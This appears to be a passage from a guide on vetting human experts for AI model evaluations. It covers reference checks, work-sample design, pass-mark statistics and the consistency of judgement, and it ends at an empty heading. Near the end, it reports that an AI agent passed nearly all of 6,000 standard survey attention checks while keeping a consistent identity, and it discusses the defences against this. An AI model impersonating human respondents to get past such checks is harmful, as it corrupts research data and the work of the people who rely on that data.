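An employer can confirm that a candidate worked there, when, and under what title. Many won't say more because they fear a legal dispute. An employment check can therefore expose an invented job, but it can't show whether the candidate ran the experiments or ordered the supplies. It also won't reveal what else the candidate was doing at the time. In July 2025 a software engineer admitted to secretly holding jobs at several Silicon Valley startups at once. Nolan (2025), in *An over-employed engineer was caught secretly working for multiple Silicon Valley startups*, reports that founders said he had done brilliantly in interviews and had faked credentials. In evaluation work, a second job matters more if it is with a rival developer, and the organisation has to ask the candidate about that.

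Fraudsters can defeat employment checks by inventing the employer. Several of Losowsky's applicants had supposedly worked for the same software company. Its web address led nowhere, and it seemed to exist only on LinkedIn. The FBI has found helpers setting up front businesses in the United States that claim to supply short-term technical workers. LinkedIn connections don't prove employment either. According to IT Brew's *An AI security company's tango with a deepfake applicant* (2026), impostors have posed as employees of iProov, an identity verification company, and connected with its real new staff to look more credible.

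A reference can supply what the employer's records leave out, because a referee may have watched the candidate work. But even an honest, independent reference is useless if it describes someone other than the applicant. One of Losowsky's suspicious applicants listed a company where Losowsky knew someone, who confirmed the job and recommended the man highly. After an evasive interview, Losowsky sent this contact a screenshot of the applicant, and the contact replied that this was definitely not the person they had hired.

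Once the organisation knows that the referee and candidate really worked together, it should ask about the task in the competence profile. "Is she a good virologist?" invites praise. These questions are harder to answer with praise alone:

- **What did she do herself, and who did the rest?** A useful answer names a method and probably another person. "She was central to the project" could describe almost anyone on it. The referee should also say how they know, since a head of department may never have seen the candidate at the bench.
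- **Can you describe a case he got wrong, and how he found out?** Everyone who has done difficult work for long has made mistakes. A referee who can't think of one either didn't see much of the work or doesn't want to say. The interesting part is what happened next. A grader who noticed his own error and corrected it is safer than one whose colleagues had to argue with him for a week.
- **When did she last say that a question was outside her field?** This matters because evaluations tend to drift into neighbouring subjects. A bench virologist will sooner or later meet a question about computational design, and if she guesses without saying so, nobody may notice.

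It helps to end by asking the referee about the actual decision, for example whether they would let this person judge a beginner's failed experiment without a second opinion. Some referees who have been generous until then will hesitate.

Referees tend to be lenient. Most like the candidate or have no reason to hurt their chances, and they lose nothing if the person turns out to be bad at the job. Good references are therefore nearly worthless, but bad ones are quite informative. Suppose again that 20 of 100 applicants are suitable, and that 95% of the suitable ones and 85% of the others get a warm reference (invented figures). Then 87 people have warm references, and only 19 of them, or 22%, are suitable, which is barely better than picking at random. Of the 13 people without one, 12 are unsuitable. An organisation should therefore listen for hesitation and follow it up, while remembering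 that a lukewarm reference may come from a rival.

References are even less reliable because candidates choose their own referees. Someone who impressed three colleagues out of ten will name those three. The organisation can get around this by picking a co-author from one of the candidate's papers, or by asking each referee who else saw the work. It should tell the candidate first and let them exclude people, because they may not want their current employer to know they are looking for work, or may have reported a former boss for misconduct. In a small field, it also has to ask referees about friendships and financial ties with the candidate, since two experts could easily recommend each other to the same supplier.

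### How well these checks predict performance

Personnel psychologists have spent decades measuring which hiring methods predict how well people do a job. They express the result as a validity, written *r*, which is the correlation between a candidate's score on the method and their later performance. A validity of 0 means that the score is no guide at all, and 1 means that it ranks everyone perfectly. If both quantities follow normal distributions, a candidate above the median on the check is also above the median in performance with probability

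1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

The standard estimates used to come from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) re-examined the evidence in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* and concluded that most of the methods are considerably less predictive than psychologists had thought. The table gives both sets of figures. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same job-related questions and the interviewers score the answers on a fixed scale. A work sample is a piece of the actual job. Because validity varies between workplaces, the final column gives the figure that a method's validity should exceed in about nine settings out of ten.

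| Method | Validity, Schmidt and Hunter | Validity, Sackett and colleagues | Chance of above-median performance (revised figure) | Low end of revised validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% | −0.01 |
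| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% | −0.07 |

None of these methods comes close to certainty, and years of experience barely improves on the 50% a coin toss would give. The chances are better for candidates who stand out. About 79% of people in the top tenth on a structured interview would be above-median performers, compared with 55% of those in the top tenth by years of experience.

Schmidt and Hunter put the correlation between reference checks and job performance at 0.26, which means that of two candidates, the one with better references has a 58% chance of doing the job better. Sackett and colleagues lowered most of Schmidt and Hunter's figures but have no revised one for references. If 0.26 is also too high, references predict even less. Structured interviews predict performance much better than unstructured ones, so it seems worth asking every referee the same questions and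 scoring the answers, although these studies didn't test whether that helps.

The dispute over the new figures is mostly about one statistical correction. Ideally, researchers would test all the applicants, hire them regardless of their scores and see how well they did the job. In practice, researchers often run a concurrent study, in which they test people who already have the job and compare their scores with supervisors' ratings. Because the weakest applicants were never hired, employees' scores may lie closer together, which makes the correlation look smaller than it would be among applicants. This is called range restriction, and researchers correct for it by adjusting the correlation upwards.

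For cognitive ability tests, the average correlation in the studies behind the 1998 figure was 0.28. Correcting for unreliable supervisor ratings raised it to 0.36, and correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51. Sackett and colleagues also correct for unreliable ratings, but they argue that the range restriction correction was far too large. It assumed that applicants' scores were 1.5 times as spread out as employees' scores. In a concurrent study, that could happen only if the employer had hired people using a measure that correlated at least 0.80 with the test, which they consider implausible.

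On average, the most extreme case that Sackett and colleagues consider plausible is an employer that hires the top 5% of applicants on a measure that correlates 0.50 with the test. If scores are normally distributed, the applicants' spread would be only about 1.13 times the employees'. Since researchers rarely know the true ratio in concurrent studies, Sackett and colleagues recommend making no correction unless there is sound evidence for one.

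*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) challenges this reasoning. Other critics say that leaving out the correction is itself a subjective decision that pushes the estimates down, and that the revision should have separated complex jobs from simple ones. The last objection could matter here, because evaluating AI models is complex work. But the correction can't explain every change in the table. The new figure for work samples comes from a more recent analysis of 54 studies, which did not correct for range restriction, and Sackett and colleagues agree with that choice.

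The dispute makes only a limited difference to an organisation hiring evaluators, because on either set of figures structured interviews and work samples predict performance much better than years of experience. Using the 1998 figures raises the chance from 64% to 67% for a structured interview, from 61% to 68% for a work sample, and from 52% to 56% for years of experience. *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance*, from SIOP, the professional society for industrial psychologists, suggests that structured interviews may be the strongest predictor, whereas Schmidt and Hunter ranked work samples first.

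For an organisation with little hiring experience, the low end of the range may be a better guide than the average. Structured interviews have the highest average but vary a good deal between workplaces, presumably because some interviewers write better questions than others. Job knowledge tests and work samples have lower averages, but their low ends are higher.

The choice of method also affects who is turned away. In the American data that Sackett and colleagues compiled, the average gap between white and Black candidates' scores was 0.23 standard deviations for structured interviews, 0.54 for job knowledge tests and 0.67 for work samples. Sackett and colleagues warn that the data mix applicants with people already in the job, so the exact sizes are uncertain. An organisation that needs a varied group of testers has a reason to combine a work sample with a structured interview instead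 of setting a high pass mark on the work sample alone.

All of these studies concern ordinary jobs, and their results may not fully carry over to evaluating AI models. Most measured performance by asking supervisors. A supervisor can see whether a clerk or a mechanic is doing well, but the manager of a virology evaluation often can't tell whether an expert's verdict was right, which is why they hired the expert. A fluent, punctual grader could therefore get excellent ratings despite giving wrong answers. The applicant pool is also different. If every applicant has a doctorate and ten years in the field, neither helps in choosing between them.

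The low figure for years of experience is based on how long people had worked, not on whether they had ever done the task in question, so it's no reason to drop recent hands-on work from the competence profile.

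## Testing task-specific knowledge with practical exercises

Someone can have a genuine doctorate, recent laboratory experience and good references, and still fail to notice that a model's answer is wrong. The most direct way to check for this is a work sample that the organisation scores against answers it has already established. Work samples are far from perfect predictors of performance, but they test whether a candidate can make the decisions in the competence profile, which a CV can't show.

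### Building the exercise

The exercise should call for the same kind of decision as the evaluation. People who will grade a model's answers should grade some answers, and people who will write test questions should write a few. Many people know the facts of a field but can't apply them to a messy case, so an exam on those facts is a weaker test, though it is easier to mark.

Suppose an organisation needs doctors to grade a model's answers to people who think they may have diabetes. To build the exercise, it can start by putting realistic questions to several models and collecting their answers. Real model answers are fluent, which makes their mistakes hard to spot, whereas a faulty answer that a person writes from scratch often looks faulty. The organisation also has to know what is wrong with each answer, and the easiest way to ensure this is to plant an error in an answer that experts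 consider sound.

Some errors should take more understanding to notice than others. A common blood test for diabetes, HbA1c, measures how much sugar has attached itself to the haemoglobin in red blood cells, and a result of 6.5% or more usually indicates diabetes. From a sound explanation of this test, the organisation could make four faulty ones:

| Depth of the error | What the faulty answer contains | Who would probably catch it |
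|---|---|---|
| A wrong fact | A threshold of 7.5% | Anyone who looks it up |
| A true fact in the wrong place | The usual threshold, used to rule out diabetes that began in pregnancy | Someone who has studied diabetes |
| A rule that fails for this person | Reassurance about a result of 5.8% for someone who has mentioned an illness that destroys red blood cells early | Someone who understands how the test works |
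| A missing warning | A correct account of the test, but no advice to get urgent help, for someone who is very thirsty, losing weight and vomiting | Someone who has treated such patients |

Results are worth recording by depth of error as well as in total, because a candidate who catches only factual errors can do no more than a layperson with a search engine.

The patient whose red blood cells die early is an edge case, where the textbook rule fails. Those cells have had less time to collect sugar, so the result looks healthier than it should. Candidates can work this out if they understand the test, but not if they have only memorised the threshold. A good way to find edge cases is to ask practitioners when they last followed a rule and turned out to be wrong. The organisation should leave out the merely exotic ones, since a candidate who misses them may still grade ordinary answers well.

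Around half of the answers that candidates grade should contain no error, or a candidate who objects to everything will get full marks. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of AI tutors, used an entry test with this balance. Undergraduates who wanted to check its science questions first had to sort ten sample questions. Five were well formed, and five had factual errors, ambiguous wording or unrealistic difficulty. The pass mark was eight, so someone who rejected all ten would have failed with a score of five, and someone who guessed would have had about a 5% chance of passing. Some of the error-free answers should also use an unfamiliar but valid method, to identify graders who mark such answers down.

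A few items should lie outside the candidate's field, where the right response is "I can't judge this". For doctors who treat adults, one such item could be an answer about insulin for a toddler. Candidates need to know beforehand that they may decline, because people taking an exam usually assume that a blank answer loses marks. To stop them from declining everything difficult, the organisation can count a refusal within their declared field as a wrong answer.

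These items need their own pass mark. If a 20-item test has three of them and a pass mark of 16, a candidate can bluff on all three and still pass. *SafeTutors* gave its crowd workers an "unsure" label for the main job and told them to use it only if they still couldn't decide after rereading the definitions. But its entry test asked them to confirm or reject a category, so it couldn't show whether they would use the label well.

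Rejected candidates will also have seen the exercise items, so exercises for biology or security roles should use harmless tasks that need the same skill. For example, a virologist can show that they know how to diagnose a failed experiment without reading anything about a dangerous virus.

### The answer key and the conditions of the test

An answer with a planted error may also contain errors the test writer didn't notice. Two or three experts who haven't seen the key should therefore take the test and write down everything they think is wrong. If they disagree with the writer about an item and can't resolve the disagreement by discussion, the item doesn't belong in a test of knowledge.

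Organisations usually have people they already trust write the answer key. For *MENLO* (2025), which measures how native-sounding models are in 47 languages, the researchers marked the practice answers themselves. For *SIQA* (2026), a benchmark on the quality of scientific images, senior annotators agreed on reference scores. But a new expert may know more than the people who wrote the key, and will lose marks when a better answer differs from it.

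Even a few errors in the answer key can greatly reduce a competent candidate's chance of passing. Suppose a candidate gives the right verdict on 85% of items and needs 16 out of 20 to pass. With a perfect key, the chance of passing is 83%. If the key is wrong on two of the 20 items, it drops to 55%, because the candidate usually gets both items right and is marked wrong. The results can reveal some of these errors. If the highest-scoring candidates do worse on an item than the lowest-scoring ones, the organisation should recheck the key for that item. It should also let candidates challenge an item and give their reasons.

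If the test has open answers, the scorer shouldn't know the candidate's name, employer or university, since a vague answer can look wiser when it comes from a famous laboratory. Removing names isn't always enough, because a candidate's writing style can also reveal where they come from. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of models on work from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) hid from the graders which model or person had produced each piece of work. They warn that style could still reveal the source, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. It therefore helps to ask candidates for short answers and score them against a checklist. The scorer can also mark everyone's answer to one question before moving on to the next, so that a candidate's brilliant first answer doesn't affect their other scores.

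Candidates can ruin a test by sharing a few items in a group chat. *SafeTutors* tested candidates on items that it kept out of the benchmark, so the test didn't expose benchmark material. An organisation that recruits all year needs several versions of each item, for example with the same misunderstanding but a different patient, and should watch for items that suddenly become easier. A candidate who pastes an item into a chatbot also sends it to the chatbot's developer, which may be the company whose model the organisation is evaluating.

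The average gap between white and Black candidates' scores on work samples is a good reason to remove anything the job doesn't need, such as tight time limits, unfamiliar software and marks for elegant English. Everyone should also get a practice item and a description of what the test covers. Giving everyone identical items can create a different problem. *MENLO* used English examples in its practice tests, although the annotators would be judging many other languages. Such a test shows whether somebody understands what "tone" and "fluency" mean in the guidelines, but not whether they can judge the tone of a text in their own language.

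### Entry tests for expert-built benchmarks

ByteDance tested candidates in two stages for *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of 1,346 professional tasks in fields such as finance, law and medicine. Candidates first took an exam in their field, then did a trial, either annotating or writing a task, under the same instructions as in the full project. At least one senior expert in the field reviewed each trial and sent back or rejected anything below standard.

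This order is sensible because the examination removes people who lack the knowledge before a senior expert spends time on them, and the trial then catches people who know their field but can't write a usable task. However, the account of recruitment doesn't include the examination questions, the pass mark or the number of people who failed. A single reviewer may also have decided some of the trials. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts to compare work from their own occupation, the experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so the result of a trial could depend quite a lot on who reviews it.

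*GDPval* required its experts to have at least four years of experience in their occupation, and they averaged 14. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. The description of recruitment doesn't include the quiz's questions or pass mark. If the quiz came after the training, as the order of the list suggests, it may have tested the experts' understanding of the project's instructions rather than their knowledge of their occupation.

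Other benchmark builders rely more on credentials and interviews. *ProfBench* (2025) generally required consultants to have spent two years at one of seven named firms or four years at another firm, and required scientists to have a doctorate from one of the world's top 100 universities. It interviewed the consultants about their experience and their ability to reason through a problem. For *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), suppliers vetted the experts with skill assessments and interviews led by a recruiter or an AI. Such an interview can show that somebody talks fluently about accounting, but a recruiter may not recognise a fluent answer that is wrong.

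Some benchmarks disclose enough for a reader to judge the test. Besides *SafeTutors*, *SIQA* and *MENLO*, they include *D2VBench* (2026), which covers everyday dilemmas about values; *ORCA* (2026), which tests whether models can translate data science code between languages and libraries; and *Large Language Model-Enhanced Relational Operators* (2026), which deals with database queries.

| Benchmark | Entry test | Standard for passing |
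|---|---|---|
| *SafeTutors* | 10 items, then a trial round of 15 or 30 | 8 of 10, then 80% agreement with reference labels |
| *D2VBench* | Closed-book theory test, then 50 cases | 85 of 100, then a kappa above 0.75 with experts' labels |
| *SIQA* | 30 images to rate | Spearman correlation above 0.8 with senior annotators' scores |
| *MENLO* | Practice tests in four categories | 80%, with retraining for those below |
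| *ORCA* | Multiple-choice quiz, workshop, then sample translations | A threshold on the quiz, then spot checks by senior reviewers |
| *Large Language Model-Enhanced Relational Operators* | Ten realistic database queries to write | A pass, with no figure |

The choice of statistic matters more than it may seem. Cohen's kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

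If each case in *D2VBench* had two equally common labels, chance agreement would be 50%, and a candidate would need at least 44 matching verdicts out of 50 to pass. This is a strict test, since someone who is right 85% of the time would pass only about 36% of the time. Because the test is about values, it may also select people who share the experts' opinions.

A Spearman correlation compares only the order in which two people rank things, so a candidate who rated every image in *SIQA*'s test one point lower than the senior annotators would get a perfect correlation of 1. That may not matter much for image quality, but an organisation that used the same standard to vet people who rate how dangerous a model's answers are could admit someone who always rates the danger one level too low. The organisation would also need to check the average difference between the candidate's ratings and the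 reference ratings.

*ORCA*'s qualification task is closest of these to the real job. Candidates had to produce correct translations, write hidden tests that would expose a wrong one, and explain their reasoning. Writing the hidden tests is a good exercise because candidates must predict how someone else could go wrong, which evaluators do all the time.

### Choosing the length and the pass mark

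A pass mark has to separate people who know the subject from people who are lucky. Suppose competent candidates get 85% of items right, weak ones get 60%, and 30% of applicants are competent (invented but plausible figures). If the items are independent of each other, the chance that somebody with accuracy *p* gets exactly *k* of *n* items right is

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Adding this up for every score from the pass mark to *n* gives the chance of passing. With 20 items and a pass mark of 16, it is 83.0% for competent candidates and 5.1% for weak ones. The share of competent people among those admitted is then

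0.30 × 0.830 / (0.30 × 0.830 + 0.70 × 0.051) ≈ 87%

Cutting the test from 20 items to 10 and the pass mark from 16 to 8 hardly changes how many competent candidates pass, but it lets through more than three times as many weak ones, because luck matters more in a short test.

| Items | Pass mark | Competent candidates who pass | Weak candidates who pass | Competent share of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
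| 10 | 8 | 82% | 17% | 68% |
| 10 | 9 | 54% | 5% | 83% |
| 20 | 15 | 93% | 13% | 76% |
| 20 | 16 | 83% | 5% | 87% |
| 20 | 17 | 65% | 2% | 95% |
| 30 | 24 | 85% | 2% | 95% |

An organisation can compensate for a short test by raising the pass mark, but it will then reject many competent candidates. Small ambiguities in the pass mark can also greatly change how many it rejects. *SafeTutors* gives the pass mark for its crowd workers as at least 80% in one place and as more than eight out of ten in another. On the assumptions here, the first rule rejects 18% of competent candidates and the second rejects 46%.

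These figures depend on who applies. If only 10% of applicants are competent, 64% of those who pass the 20-item test with a pass mark of 16 are competent, instead of 87%. The figures also assume that each item provides independent evidence. Ten questions about one experiment are not independent, since a candidate who misunderstands the experiment may get most of them wrong. Many short cases are therefore better than a few long ones with several questions each.

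Retakes weaken a test too. If everyone who fails the 10-item test gets a second attempt with new items, 31% of the weak candidates pass overall, and the share of admitted candidates who are competent falls from 68% to 57%. Retraining between attempts may be worthwhile if it makes people better at the job, but the second test should then be longer than the first.

You can't tell from the pass rate alone whether a test works. In *SafeTutors*, 24 of the 33 crowd workers who took the test passed (73%). With a pass mark of 8 out of 10, the model above would give that result if about 86% of them were competent. This is possible, because *SafeTutors* had first screened them for a science or engineering degree, good English and a strong record on the platform. But an easy test could also produce the same pass rate.

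The organisation should pay candidates for longer tests, if only because the experts with the most other work will be the first to refuse unpaid ones. *SafeTutors* paid its doctoral students $15 an hour and also reimbursed them for time in calibration sessions. That rate is unlikely to attract an experienced virologist. At $60 an hour (another invented figure), a two-hour test for 100 applicants costs $12,000.

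A short first round of 10 items, with a lenient pass mark of 7, makes this cheaper. It keeps 95% of the competent candidates and 38% of the weak ones, or about 55 people. Giving only these people the two-hour test of 20 new items costs about $6,600 and leaves the organisation with roughly 24 competent people and one weak one.

### AI help during the test

All of this assumes that candidates answer for themselves. If weak candidates consult a model and their accuracy rises from 60% to 85%, they pass as often as the competent ones, and the share of competent people among those admitted stays at 30%, the same as among the applicants. Making the test longer doesn't help, because both groups are equally accurate.

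Cheating by a minority of weak candidates is enough to spoil the result. If one in ten of them gets this help on the 20-item test, the competent share of those admitted falls from 87% to 73%. If one in five does, it falls to 63%. Experiments with novices have shown that some people don't get the full benefit of a model, but a candidate who copies its answers will score about as well as the model.

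The best evidence on how often people do this comes from online workers, who answer surveys and label data for small payments. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, studied 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly and took part in studies through the recruitment platform Prolific. The researchers matched chat histories donated by the participants with their Prolific records. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, with no detectable increase over time. Although 68% of the workers had used it for a submission at least once, the heaviest 5% of users accounted for 64% of the cases.

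The 1% figure is reassuring for survey research, but people have much more reason to cheat on an entry test, because many survey questions have no wrong answer and a test result determines whether somebody gets well-paid work. Sehgal and colleagues found that AI help was more common in studies that paid more or took longer. They also tracked only ChatGPT, although about three quarters of the workers used another AI service more than once a month. Workers who got AI help often used it for only one or two answers, and a candidate could do the same on the few hard items meant to distinguish an expert.

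The same research casts doubt on several easy remedies. Switching to multiple choice wouldn't help, since about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Forbidding AI may not be enough either. Of the assisted submissions that broke a ban on AI, 60 had a payment decision, and the workers were paid for all 60. Asking people whether they used AI is also unreliable. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11% of those asked directly said they had ever used AI on a study, and a method that concealed individual answers gave 14%. But 63% of respondents used ChatGPT weekly. If they behaved like the workers who donated their histories, the true figure would be at least 43%.

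Estimates of AI use vary widely with the platform and the task. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. They suspected AI help in fewer than 10% of responses from Prolific but in more than 80% of those from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an older platform for online piecework. They relied on signs such as pasted text and could not confirm their suspicions. Lin (2026), in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, puts reported use at close to one third for text-heavy online work, which is probably more like an entry test with written explanations than a short survey is.

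Checking afterwards for AI-written answers isn't reliable. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from online workers and 44 of those had noticed answers written by a model. The signs they mentioned most were a typical AI style and unusually fast completion, but a candidate can ask the model for a different style and wait before submitting. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

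An AI agent can also take a test with no person involved. 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reported that Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth, built an agent that answers surveys while keeping a consistent identity. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, questions such as "select 'disagree' for the third option" meant to catch people who aren't reading.

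Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing isolated checks is much easier than lasting on a managed platform, where the company tracks each account's identity, devices and behaviour over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's study rejected their reply. Still, their distinction is fair, and the field data so far mostly support it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, also funded by Prolific, in which a detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies but around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth, so the choice of supplier matters a good deal. Newer video attention checks may also help. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal study that recruited through Prolific, reports that 98% of the platform's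 respondents passed one, compared with only 17% of AI agents.

An AI agent that applied for expert work would also have to pass the identity checks. The more likely problem is therefore a real applicant using a chatbot in another window, and attention checks don't detect that.

### Four ways to deal with it

Live questioning works best as a follow-up to a written test, with questions about the candidate's own answers. An interviewer might ask, "You marked this one as unsafe. What would the patient have to tell you before you changed your mind?" This is hard to prepare for, but someone who did the reasoning will usually have considered it. Candidates can still read out a chatbot's replies on a video call, though, and the conversation takes an expert's time.

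A short conversation also has room for only a few questions. Suppose every weak candidate has used AI to pass the written test, and the organisation then asks everyone who passed to answer five new questions and get at least four right. Even if nobody gets help this time, 34% of the weak candidates pass, and the share of admitted candidates who are competent rises only from 30% to 52%. Good follow-up questions should work better than this, because a wrong explanation reveals more than a wrong answer, but the example suggests asking about ten cases rather than two or three.

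A supervised test at a university or test centre, on a computer that can't reach an AI model, gives the cleanest result. But experts look things up in their real work, and a closed-book test such as *D2VBench*'s partly rewards memory. Providing a fixed collection of papers and reference works on the same computer would solve most of that problem. Webcam supervision is cheaper and saves candidates the journey, but the camera may not show a phone beside the screen. Blocking copy and paste on a test taken at home is weaker still, since candidates can photograph the questions. When Xu and Malkin tried blocking it on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell, but so did the quality of the answers.

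Asking for reasons is useful even when nobody cheats. A candidate may reject a faulty answer because they dislike its tone, and the score alone would credit them with finding the error. Written reasons can also alert the organisation to a mistake in the answer key. They are poor protection against candidates using AI, because models produce convincing explanations for both right and wrong verdicts. They are more informative when candidates have to add something that isn't in the item, such as a similar case from their own work and what happened next. A model can invent such a case, but the candidate will then have to defend it in the interview.

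The last option is to allow AI and score what the candidate adds. Every candidate gets the same cases and a model's verdicts, some of which are wrong. Suppose the model is right on 12 of 20 cases. A candidate who accepts every verdict scores 12. One who corrects six of the eight errors but spoils one correct verdict scores 17. One who distrusts the model and changes 14 verdicts might correct all eight errors but spoil six correct verdicts, scoring 14. Counting corrections and spoiled verdicts separately distinguishes these candidates. The method also resembles the work of evaluators who use AI to get through their material.

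This test is demanding to maintain. Before each round of hiring, the organisation has to try the items on the strongest models that candidates can use and discard any item that one of them gets right, because a candidate could copy the correction from that model. The organisation also needs experts who can recognise the remaining errors, and they may be hard to find in a field where models already outscore most specialists.

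People who provide a human baseline should take a supervised test without AI, since their scores are supposed to represent what people can do alone. For graders who will have AI tools at work, the corrections test is closer to the job. A short live discussion can then show whether the corrections are their own.

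## Testing judgement when there is no answer key

Practical exercises depend on an answer key, but many of the verdicts an evaluation needs don't have one. Nobody can look up whether a chatbot's reply to a suicidal teenager was good enough, or whether flawed laboratory instructions would still have saved a beginner a month of work. An expert has to weigh competing considerations, and two people who know the same facts may weigh them differently. The organisation therefore needs indirect evidence that a candidate's judgement is sound.

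### When intuition deserves trust

Experienced people often reach a verdict before they can explain it. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) asked when such verdicts deserve trust. Klein had spent much of his career studying how firefighters and other professionals make good decisions under pressure, and Kahneman much of his showing how professionals go wrong. To their surprise, they agreed on two conditions. Certain signs in the environment must reliably go with certain outcomes, and the person must have had long practice in that environment, with quick and clear feedback.

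Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, although at first they couldn't say how. When researchers asked them about specific cases, they described a range of signs, some of them not yet in the medical literature. A share trader may have as much experience but can learn little from it, because any public sign that a share will rise is already reflected in the price. Feedback can also be misleading. An early 20th-century doctor seemed good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid, but he was infecting them by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands to check his hunches.

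In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that researchers disagreed about experts largely because they had studied different kinds of work. He found expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and accountants, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Broadly, experts did well when they judged things that stay the same, in repeated tasks they could break into parts, and badly when they had to judge what people would do.

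Personnel selectors are also on the list of poor performers, which should worry anyone who vets experts. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how well they would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no value, but he still felt sure of them.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both lists because they are good at some parts of their job and bad at others. An auditor may be excellent at checking unpaid invoices but poor at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and consider it the rule. The two conditions therefore apply to tasks, not professions. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) suggests that important tasks in intelligence analysis and legal reasoning may meet the conditions,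 although Shanteau put intelligence analysts and judges among the poor performers. Both could be right, because an analyst may soon learn whether she correctly identified a vehicle in a photograph but never learn whether she was right about a government's intentions.

The table applies the two conditions to some typical evaluation tasks. The entries are inferences from how people in these jobs normally find out they were wrong.

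| Judgement | Are there regular signs? | Is there prompt, clear feedback? | Trust in an experienced person's first impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this change to the code fix the fault? | Yes | Yes, when the code runs | High |
| Why did this routine experiment fail? | Mostly | Usually, when someone repeats it | Fairly high, for methods they have used |
| Where would a beginner misread these instructions? | Mostly | Only for people who train beginners | High for teachers, low for others |
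| Would this reply help somebody in a crisis? | Some | Rarely, since nobody sees what the reader does next | Low |
| How much does this model raise the chance of an attack? | Hardly any | Almost never | Very low |

The experts themselves often can't tell which row they are in. According to Kahneman and Klein, correct and faulty intuitions feel the same, and confidence depends more on whether the information forms a coherent story than on its quality. This is a particular problem with language models, whose answers are usually coherent even when they are wrong. Before accepting "I've seen hundreds of these" as proof of judgement, an organisation should ask how the candidate found out which ones they got wrong.

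### Consistency

The simplest test of judgement without an answer key is to show a grader the same case twice. If the grader passes an answer in the morning and fails it in the afternoon, one of the verdicts must be wrong, even if nobody knows which.

Experts judge inconsistently more often than one might expect. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher made a formula for each clinician that gave each part of the test the same weight the clinician did. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied. Each formula contained only the clinician's own method, so it presumably did better because it applied that method consistently. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study of pathologists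 who looked at the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline finding, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

To measure this in a candidate, the organisation can repeat some cases after a few hours or days, with the name or the order of the details changed so that they are harder to recognise. Suppose a grader has a settled view of each case but departs from it at random in a share *e* of verdicts. Two verdicts on the same case will then differ with probability

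2*e*(1 − *e*)

A candidate who reverses 18% of the repeated cases is therefore slipping about 10% of the time.

Counting reversals isn't enough, because a grader who passes everything never reverses a verdict. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio, or CWS, deals with this by also measuring whether the person distinguishes between cases:

CWS = variation between different cases / variation between repeats of the same case

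In the invented example below, three candidates each rate how dangerous four answers are, from 1 to 10, and later rate them again.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 2, then 3 | 5, then 5 | 7, then 8 | 9, then 9 | 65 |
| Candidate B | 2, then 6 | 5, then 3 | 7, then 4 | 9, then 6 | 1.2 |
| Candidate C | 5, then 5 | 5, then 5 | 5, then 6 | 5, then 5 | 1.0 |

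Candidate A's average ratings for the four answers are 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 9. Their variance is 8.17, which we multiply by two, because each answer was rated twice, to get 16.3. The average variance within A's pairs of ratings is 0.25, so the ratio is 16.3 / 0.25, or about 65. Random ratings would give a ratio of around 1, so this test can't distinguish B or C from someone rating at random. B sees differences between the answers but doesn't reproduce them the second time, while C's ratings are very consistent but show no differences between answers. The ratio is unstable with only four answers, so a real test would need many more.

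The ratio also can't show whether a candidate is paying attention to the right thing. Someone who always rates longer answers as more dangerous would get an excellent score. On tasks with known answers, the ratio ranked people only moderately well. Its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.46 among 20 students doing mental arithmetic and 0.68 among 12 golfers putting at a target. A low ratio is therefore a good reason to doubt a candidate, but a high ratio isn't enough to accept one without more testing.

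### Calibration

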